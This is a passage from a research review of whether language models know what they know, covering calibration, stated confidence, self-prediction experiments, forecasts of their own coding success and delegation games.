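In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the 8B model on one set of maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning. Agreement between samples is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer when the model reasons, although the model also makes fewer errors.

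Token probability lost more of its reliability. In the 8B model, answers with higher token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off but, in at least some tests, more likely to be wrong when it was on. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a related problem in models that answer questions about images, and offers an explanation. The model has often stated its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer, so the high probability mostly reflects consistency with what it has just written. A researcher who used only token probability could therefore conclude that reasoning had destroyed a model's self-knowledge, even though asking the same model for its confidence might show an improvement.

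Reasoning training usually rewards right answers and ignores confidence, but developers can change that. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward counts both. It gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between *q* and the outcome, as in the Brier score. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then

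$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The model's expected reward is therefore highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. A logarithmic penalty would also reward accurate confidence, but it could favor a deliberate error. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would receive zero. With the squared penalty, the first answer receives 0.25 on average and the second still receives zero, so the model cannot increase its expected reward by giving up accuracy for a better confidence score.

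## What a model's confidence reflects: itself, or the difficulty of the question

Confidence based only on how hard a question is for language models in general can produce a high AUROC, because models tend to fail on the same questions.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 60 right and fail on the same 20. Of the remaining 20, A alone gets 10 right and B alone gets the other 10 right. A forecaster who knows only how hard each question is gives high confidence to the first 60, medium confidence to the 20 that only one model gets right, and low confidence to the 20 that both models fail. These forecasts predict A's success with an AUROC of 0.98, and they predict B's equally well. On the 20 questions that only one model gets right, their AUROC for either model is 0.5, no better than chance.

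A test of privileged access must therefore compare the model's forecast of its own success with another forecast of it, such as a second model's or the average of many models' forecasts. The contested questions matter most, because general difficulty does not help predict the model's success on them.

### Twenty models with a similar sense of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated confidence, covering 20 models from seven developers on six benchmarks. Before answering each question, the model wrote a brief explanation, then a yes or no on whether it could answer correctly. Moran and Whiting removed helpful material from some benchmarks. Removing the Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, for example, turned it from a reading test into a test of general knowledge.

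Yes-or-no judgements are hard to compare because some models answer yes far more often than others. If model A answers yes to the 80 easiest of 100 questions and model B to the 50 easiest, they disagree on 30 questions even if they rank all 100 in the same order. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model answers yes when its hidden level of confidence is above its own cut-off, and estimates how closely two models' hidden levels agree. They then looked for factors that could account for the agreement among all the models.

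The table gives the share of variation that the two largest factors explain. It also shows how closely the main confidence factor matched the main factor in the models' performance, first on all questions and then on contested ones. A question is contested if between 10% and 90% of models got it right and between 10% and 90% said yes to it.

| Benchmark | Largest factor | Second factor | Match, all questions | Match, contested questions |
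|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual and legal questions the models judge difficulty in the same way and differ mainly in their cut-offs. The evidence for a single factor is strongest on MMLU-Pro and weakest on LegalBench, where the second factor is almost as large as the first. Moran and Whiting attribute part of the second factor to noisy estimates from models that almost always answer yes or almost always answer no. On mathematics and programming the data violated the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

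The shared sense of difficulty identifies questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong, but it mostly stops matching performance on the contested questions in between. Part of this drop is automatic, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which lowers any correlation.

### Comparing models two at a time

Models could share a sense of which questions are difficult and still know something about their own strengths. Moran and Whiting looked for this self-knowledge with a measure they call pairwise calibration. It measures whether, when one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first is more likely to be the one that gets it right.

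Suppose model A is strong in Roman history, model B is strong in chemistry, and each gets 65 of 100 questions right. If A is more confident on the history questions and B on the chemistry questions, the more confident model will usually be the one that answers correctly, and Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, will be positive. If their differences in confidence are unrelated to their strengths, τ will be close to zero.

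τ can also be high without such knowledge when one model can answer more questions than the other. Suppose A can answer the 80 easiest questions and B the 50 easiest, and each says yes to exactly those. On the 30 questions that only A can answer, only A says yes, so τ is 1. Yet both models use the same ranking of difficulty, and each has only a rough estimate of how far down the ranking it can answer. That takes much less self-knowledge than identifying which facts it lacks.

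The average τ was very small, at 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, but too large to be due to chance. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the link disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH the average τ was 0.072, and the link persisted between equally accurate models. Almost all of it came from pairs in which one model had reasoning training and the other did not, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs of reasoning models and pairs of ordinary models showed no significant link. Judging by the models' explanations, the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it, which may explain the difference. Moran and Whiting consider this a workaround, because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its abilities without using them.

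An attempted solution is a good basis for an answer if a user only needs a reliable yes or no. But the explanation is incomplete. If an attempt shows whether a model can solve a problem, two reasoning models that solve different problems should also show a positive link, and they don't. Perhaps this is because a model often says yes just as firmly after an attempt that ends in a wrong answer.

Moran and Whiting also asked single models for the same judgement 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. They compared this with the average of one judgement from each model. The average predicted a model's success better than the model's own replies in six of seven cases and about equally well in the seventh. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.73 and 0.75.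 This comparison favours the group because averaging over different models cancels out some of their individual errors, which asking one model repeatedly cannot do.

The explanations contained information that the yes-or-no replies left out. A simple classifier that used features of the question and counts of words like "maybe" and "wait" in the explanation predicted Gemini Flash's success on LegalBench with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own replies. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on marked answers.

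A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%, so the test could miss a modest amount of self-specific information. Some SQuAD questions may also be ambiguous without their passages. Moran and Whiting did not test whether self-specific knowledge grows with capability, although their models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, span about two years of progress.

### Can another model judge just as well?

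Training a model to predict success gives it a better chance to use whatever it knows about itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

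A model with the relevant factual knowledge can recognise a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that larger models were better at judging answers from models of every size. Factual knowledge can therefore improve a model's judgement of its own answers without giving it any privileged access, and this may explain why discrimination rises with model size.

When the predictors saw only the questions, Llama forecast its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen scored 78.2% on the same kind of task. These figures are weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting success would do as well.

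Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor, built on Qwen3 8B, on the graded answers of eight models. The table compares its AUROC with that of a predictor trained only on answers from the model in question.

| Model whose success is predicted | Trained on that model | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (predicting itself) | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
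| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Qwen3 8B predicted its own success better when trained on other models' records as well as its own. The general predictor also did at least as well on two models left out of its training as predictors made for those models. It had the advantage of training on eight times as many marked answers as each specific predictor, but most of the information it used was still common to many models. The direct comparison of self-prediction with cross-prediction covered two models of similar size, so it can't show whether any self-specific part grows with factual knowledge.

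Agreement between models may have hidden a small self-specific signal in tests like these. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from its internal activity as it read a question, and others to predict the same model's success from another model's activity. On full sets of questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that one model would succeed usually applied to the other.

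Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the classifier that read the model's own activity now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The table shows its AUROC advantage over the best competing classifier in a later run that added a 32B model.

| Model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
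|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

There was no advantage in mathematics. This may be because the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem, while whether a model remembers a fact depends on its training.

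The method probably exaggerates the advantage. The questions were chosen so that the first model fails whenever the second succeeds, so any sign of success in the second model's activity predicts failure for the first. But this can happen only if the second model's activity contains information specific to that model, so the result is still evidence that networks hold some private information about which facts they know.

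Qwen3 32B's advantage was no larger than that of the models a quarter of its size. This comparison is the closest any of these studies of correctness comes to testing whether the self-specific part grows, but it includes only one larger model, which is also from a newer generation than the 7B Qwen model.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known positive result concerns whether models can predict their own behaviour, not whether they can tell if their answers are correct. Binder and colleagues trained models on about 30,000 questions about their own responses. For example, a model might read the words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to give the second letter of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the word or any reasoning. The researchers also trained a second model on the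 same record of the first model's responses, then tested both on kinds of task that were not in the training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

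Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions partly followed the change, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict.

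If models predict their own behavior by simulating their response in one step, they should fail when the response is too long for that, and they did. They could not predict the main character of a story they would write, the tone of a film review or the length of a response better than by always guessing the most common outcome. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would drop an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Training models to predict their own behavior did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

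Even where self-simulation works, it may not reveal whether an answer is true. A model can find the second letter of its answer from the answer alone, but determining whether the answer is right also requires information about the world or a sign of how reliably the model learned the fact.

One hint that privileged access grows with capability is that GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to simulate a response and extract a property from it in one step. But a result from one weak model does not establish a trend, and they did not test a series of sizes.

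A model may also predict itself better than a second model does because the second model is too different from it to learn its habits. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection and describes a test that accounts for how similar the models are. The test used 21 open models with 1.5B to 405B parameters, including versions of the same model that differ only in the random seed used for training.

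Song, Mahowald and Hu took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probability a model assigned to one sentence than to the other. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model. The researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were, and the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result.

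Song, Mahowald and Hu repeated the analysis with only the largest models and again found no privileged access. Larger models were better at answering the questions. Models with at least 70B parameters identified the grammatical sentence more often when asked than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence, while smaller models did the reverse. In this test, knowledge about language grew with size, but privileged access did not appear at any size. However, the models had not been trained in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues found was necessary for privileged access, and the result for grammar may not hold for factual knowledge.

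Research on models' explanations of their answers gives a more favourable result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether an explanation helps an outside model predict what the first model will do in other cases. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not produce reasoning. The comparison did not match models as closely as the grammar test did, so some of the advantage could still be due to similarity rather than self-knowledge.

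### Generic self-descriptions

Predicting a single response is different from knowing how a model tends to perform. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their results on nine evaluations of their behaviour, such as whether they lie under pressure or give in when a user disputes a correct answer. One evaluation measured accuracy in each of 57 MMLU subjects, so asking a model to predict its results is close to asking what it knows. The table shows how well different forecasts correlated with a model's actual results.

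| Forecast | Accuracy by subject | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given only a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The same, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, shown the questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' actual results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

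Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI in general did not. Both averages benefit because individual errors cancel out, as in Moran and Whiting's comparison. But even without averaging, the models' forecasts about themselves fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 compared with 0.27).

Models find the same subjects hard, so their accuracy by subject contained little information specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was particular to one model. Accuracy on individual facts may be more model-specific, since Ashuach and colleagues' models differed on about a fifth of factual questions.

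Naming the model in the question changed the level of its forecast. Models given only a description forecast a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent when a high rate would be harmful. Naming the model raised the forecast when a high rate would be desirable, as with accuracy. This kind of bias could harm calibration without affecting discrimination.

Blandfort and Pawar's study, unlike most of the others, tested whether the self-specific part grows with capability. It compared six small and mid-sized models with three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. It measured how much a model's forecast added to what the average of other models' results already predicted. The forecast added 0.13 for the smaller models, 0.08 for the frontier models without reasoning and 0.11 for the frontier models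 with reasoning. When forecasting from a description alone, frontier models were also not clearly more accurate than smaller ones. The difference was 0.02, with a margin of error wide enough to include a modest improvement. Across all the models, those that were more accurate on MMLU tended to describe themselves slightly better, but with so few models this could be chance.

However, some experiments that insert a concept into a network's activity suggest that more capable models are better at noticing it.

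### Can training install specific self-knowledge?

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. In one version, models learned how often they would agree with certain kinds of statement compared with a typical model. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B was much better at predicting how the wording of new kinds of statement would affect its replies. The correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.47 to 0.84. But the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to describe, so a trained model could partly be describing how it behaved before training. The improvement did not carry over consistently to the nine evaluations.

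They then used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-descriptions and its general behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single response is present in the network's activity while the model produces it, so training only has to connect that activity to a report. A tendency across many situations is not present in any one run of the network. If they are right, a model should learn to report whether it knows a particular fact more easily than how much it knows about medicine. The experiment with invented events fits this, since a small Qwen model became better at reporting which invented facts it had learned.

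### Confidence as willingness to commit

A model's stated confidence could also reflect something specific to the model other than what it knows. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they stated their confidence.

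Kumaran first tested four models without reasoning on MMLU-Pro and multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA. Confidence on a scale of ten labels predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. It usually predicted the model's later choice better, by a median of 0.13. When confidence was a number from 0 to 100, the median gap was 0.20. Token probabilities predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted the later choice about as well as they predicted correctness.

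These gaps alone don't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers, even if that confidence is just a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right at close to chance. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap.

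Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of correctness, so removing what they capture does not remove all information about it. Still, the result is a problem for studies that treat stated confidence as a direct measure of what a model knows. The eight models do not form a series of sizes or generations, so the experiment does not show whether stated confidence tracks correctness more closely as models learn more.

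## Forecasts of own success, and games that test confidence through choices

Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence partly measures a model's tendency to stick with an answer it has already given. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model to forecast its success before it answers. They can also infer its confidence from its choices in a game where only those choices, and not how modest it sounds, affect its score.

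### Forecasts before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks with automatic tests from BigCodeBench. Each model first estimated its chance of solving the task in one attempt, after a warning in the prompt that a wrong claim of success could lead to a very serious mistake. It then wrote the code in a separate conversation. Reasoning models ran with reasoning switched off, since they could otherwise have solved the task before making the forecast.

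Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their confidence tended to be higher on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four tests of general ability. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with ability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in ability, and AUROC appeared to rise. Most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models, and so few models provide only weak evidence of a trend.

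### Accepting and declining paid work

In an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* (2025), the same researchers calculated what such forecasts would be worth to a contractor who earns $1 for a working program and loses $1 for a failed one. If a model can do a share *f* of the tasks on offer, its average profit per task is

$$\text{profit} = f \cdot \text{TPR} - (1 - f) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

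The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of tasks a model accepts among those it can do, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share it accepts among those it can't do. The researchers weighted the tasks so that each model could do half of them. On average, a perfect forecaster then earns 50 cents per task, and a model that accepts tasks at random earns nothing.

If GPT-4.1 took its forecasts at face value, it would accept every task and earn nothing. With the best cut-off, chosen in hindsight, it would earn about 10 cents. By the formula, its acceptance rate would then be only 20 percentage points higher for tasks it can do than for tasks it can't. Llama 3 70B, the least capable of the 15 models, earned the most at face value because it was less overconfident than the others. Profit at the best cut-off depends only on discrimination, and it did not rise with ability in any model family.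 The later paper, which found the improvement in Claude, added two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

In that paper, Barkan and colleagues also let the models choose which contracts to accept. Each model was offered nine in a row. For each one, it forecast its own success, then accepted or declined, and it learned the result if it accepted. GPT-4.1 changed little and made roughly zero profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It had raised its threshold for accepting work, which let it profit from its existing ability to distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained mainly in the same way. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

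The choice of contracts limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, leaving out the tasks on which the models differed. A model could therefore earn the full 50 cents by knowing which tasks are hard for models in general, and in earlier comparisons, models largely shared this sense of difficulty.

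The models' decisions closely followed their forecasts. Nearly all fit a fixed cut-off at a given level of past profit, and the cut-offs were cautious. But each model wrote its forecast immediately before its decision, in the same reply, which makes consistency easy. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found less consistency. On Humanity's Last Exam, models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, although their stated confidence was good enough to support a better policy.

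*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* measured the models' confidence before they had the option to abstain. Once they had it, confidence affected their decision to abstain about ten times as strongly as the factors tested as alternative explanations. The findings are compatible if models apply a threshold to their confidence but rarely move it when the stakes change.

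### Forecasts during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI and five Claude models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for a new forecast of success after every call. They expected forecasts to improve as a model learned more about a task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because they became confident quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Most OpenAI models became somewhat better at distinguishing the two kinds of task as they went on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and models that solved more tasks typically did not have higher AUROCs.

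Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. The forecasts came from a fresh copy of each model that could read the code but not run it. The last column of the table shows the forecasts when the copy was prompted to look for bugs in the finished work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
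|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the forecasters and may have made their forecasts worse. In one case, the copy correctly named the main risk before the attempt and gave a 45% chance of success, but it gave 82% after reading a plausible solution that failed. However, the margins of error are about 0.12 to 0.15, so the differences between columns could be due to chance, and most of the values are hard to distinguish from 0.5.

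Confidence also shifted during the tasks without becoming more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 went from overconfident to underconfident, with its average forecast of success falling from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The forecast fell about as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on those it failed, and its AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

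*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The larger model succeeded in 37% of attempts and the smaller one in 20%. Their confidence in the first few steps separated successes from failures on different tasks equally well (AUROC 0.83 for both).

Much of that comes from recognising hard chores. Comparing only attempts at the same chore removes this advantage and gives an AUROC over all steps of 0.65 for both models. A rule that only ranked early steps above late ones did better, with 0.75 on the smaller model's attempts and 0.68 on the larger one's. Nearly doubling the success rate brought no visible gain in discrimination, although a test with 128 chores could have missed a small gain.

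### A teammate of known skill

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a trial when unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's correct answers by either answering each question or handing it to a teammate. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right. The model has also answered every question in a separate test, so Ackerman knows which ones it could have answered.

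If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should keep only questions it has more than a 60% chance of getting right. Suppose it faces 100 questions with well-calibrated confidence at three levels:

| Model's confidence | Questions | Right if the model answers | Right if the teammate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 12 |

The model and the teammate would each get 60 right alone. If the model keeps the first 40 questions and hands the rest to the teammate, the team gets 36 + 24 + 12 = 72. If it handed over questions at random, the team would still average 60, so the extra 12 points come from the model's self-knowledge. An overconfident model that also kept the middle group would lower the team's score to 68, even if it ranked the questions just as well.

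A model could play well by recognising questions that look hard, without using its own confidence. Ackerman therefore controlled for surface cues when measuring the correlation between the choice to answer and success in the separate test. These cues included the subject, the type of answer, human ratings of difficulty, the question's length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

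Many of the 17 models still showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3. If a model can answer half the questions correctly and keeps half of them, a correlation of 0.3 means that it can correctly answer 65% of the questions it keeps and 35% of those it hands over.

The effect was stronger in newer and more capable models on three of the four question sets, and the difference narrowly missed significance on the fourth. Part of this difference could reflect how consistently the models answer. When models kept a question, they changed their earlier answer nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models did so more often. Removing those cases reduced the newer models' advantage but did not eliminate it.

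Ackerman also compared the choices with how widely a model had spread its probability over the answer options. This tests whether a model acts on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty is a poor guide to correctness. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 and again rose with ability, so the better models both had a better confidence signal and made more use of it.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

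Ackerman used four question sets to separate the type of question from the format of the answer. They contained factual questions from SimpleQA and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, each in short-answer and multiple-choice versions. The strength of the effect did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions, or between formats.

An interim report on the same experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows how a cruder score can give a different impression. That score compares a model's accuracy on the questions it kept with its accuracy on the whole set. Eight of 11 models improved on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual ones. On those, GPT-4o kept too many questions, two older Claude models handed over too many, and DeepSeek's model too often replaced a right answer with a wrong one during the game.

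The report therefore also used a correlation between choices and earlier success, which was at most 0.32. This score depends somewhat on the model's threshold, although the report treats it as independent. In the example above, the correlation is 0.50 when the model keeps 40 questions and 0.41 when it keeps 80, although its AUROC is 0.80 both times. Some models may have scored low because of a poor threshold. Ackerman suggests this for GPT-5, which very rarely handed questions over.

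Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its self-knowledge to make the team score higher than the better of its two members, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone. Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted handing a question over were associated with questions the models tended to get right. For example, several models handed over questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them.

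In most comparisons, models' choices in the game followed their token probabilities more closely than their stated confidence did, and followed surface cues less. But in 18 experiments with open models, *Nudgeability* (2026) found that changing a sentence to express doubt instead of confidence raised the share of questions the models delegated by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a question was only weakly related to whether it could answer that question unaided. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when doing so is certain to lower their score.

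### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test without the answer it gave. Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Since any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt stating that the earlier answer was lost.

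Newer and larger models were more likely to succeed, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some may have succeeded by answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out this and two other simple strategies on both question sets only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 had done worse than GPT-4o at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging whether it is right seem to be partly separate abilities. The models Ackerman tested had none of the special training that Binder and colleagues' models needed to predict their own responses.

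### A yes-or-no test of the knowledge boundary

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with a simpler method. Each model answered 453 difficult questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. In a separate conversation, it was given each question again and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it could answer correctly. The score is the share of questions where "yes" went with a right answer or "no" with a wrong one.

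Larger and more advanced models tended to do better on the overall benchmark, which covers 15 abilities, and the knowledge-boundary score generally rose with the overall score. But the knowledge-boundary score can rise without any self-knowledge. A model that always says "yes" scores exactly its accuracy, so its score rises from 20% to 60% if it learns enough to answer 60% of the questions instead of 20%. A model that gets 20% right and always says "no" scores 80%. A coin toss gives 50% on average, whatever the model knows, so beating the benchmark's random baseline of 20.2% is not evidence of self-knowledge.

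The broader self-awareness score combines this test with three others, such as recognising one's own writing, and has no consistent relationship with model size. Qwen2.5 7B scored 31, while Qwen3 235B scored 28. Reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5 scored 56 in its reasoning version and 33 in its chat version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56 with reasoning and 66 without. The newest of the 18 models dates from August 2025, so the benchmark does not cover the large gains in factual knowledge since then.

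### Comparison with surveys of stated confidence

Overconfidence was widespread in both the coding forecasts and the surveys of stated confidence, but their results on discrimination differ. Discrimination rose with accuracy in Plaut and colleagues' survey and Cacioli's atlas, at least when weak models were included. Ackerman's game fits that pattern, but Barkan and colleagues found no such rise in the Llama and GPT families.

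Timing may explain part of the difference. In the surveys, a model could judge an answer it had already chosen, and a more knowledgeable model has more knowledge to check that answer against. When a model forecasts its success in advance, with reasoning switched off, it has no answer to check.

Claude models stand out in several of these studies. They had the highest average AUROC in the atlas, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that they did better than expected for their ability, and only the Claude family improved in the coding forecasts. This suggests that self-knowledge depends on post-training as well as on size and general ability. Strong results are not limited to Anthropic's models, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best discrimination in AgentAbstain's tests of newer agents.

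### From writing code to recalling facts

The coding results apply only partly to factual knowledge. A model may have all the knowledge a programming task requires and still fail because of one mistake among many correct steps, and predicting that mistake is different from detecting a missing fact.

Confidence signals also behave differently in code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measured the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their programs. On HumanEval+, an easier set of tasks, this average was only 0.007 to 0.012 higher for working programs than for failing ones. On BigCodeBench, the benchmark Barkan and colleagues used, some models were more confident in their failing programs than in their working ones. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model predicted its success less well on Python functions than on trivia.

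The flat trend in the GPT and Llama families is therefore good evidence that a model can get better at programming without getting better at forecasting its own success, but weak evidence about whether the same is true of factual knowledge. Ackerman's SimpleQA rounds test factual recall directly, and in those rounds the more capable models made somewhat better choices about which questions to keep.

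## Evidence from inside the network

Tests based on a model's forecasts, choices and stated confidence measure only its outputs. They understate its self-knowledge if the network holds information about its own knowledge that never reaches those outputs. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for that information directly and alter it to see whether the model's answers change.

### What a probe can show

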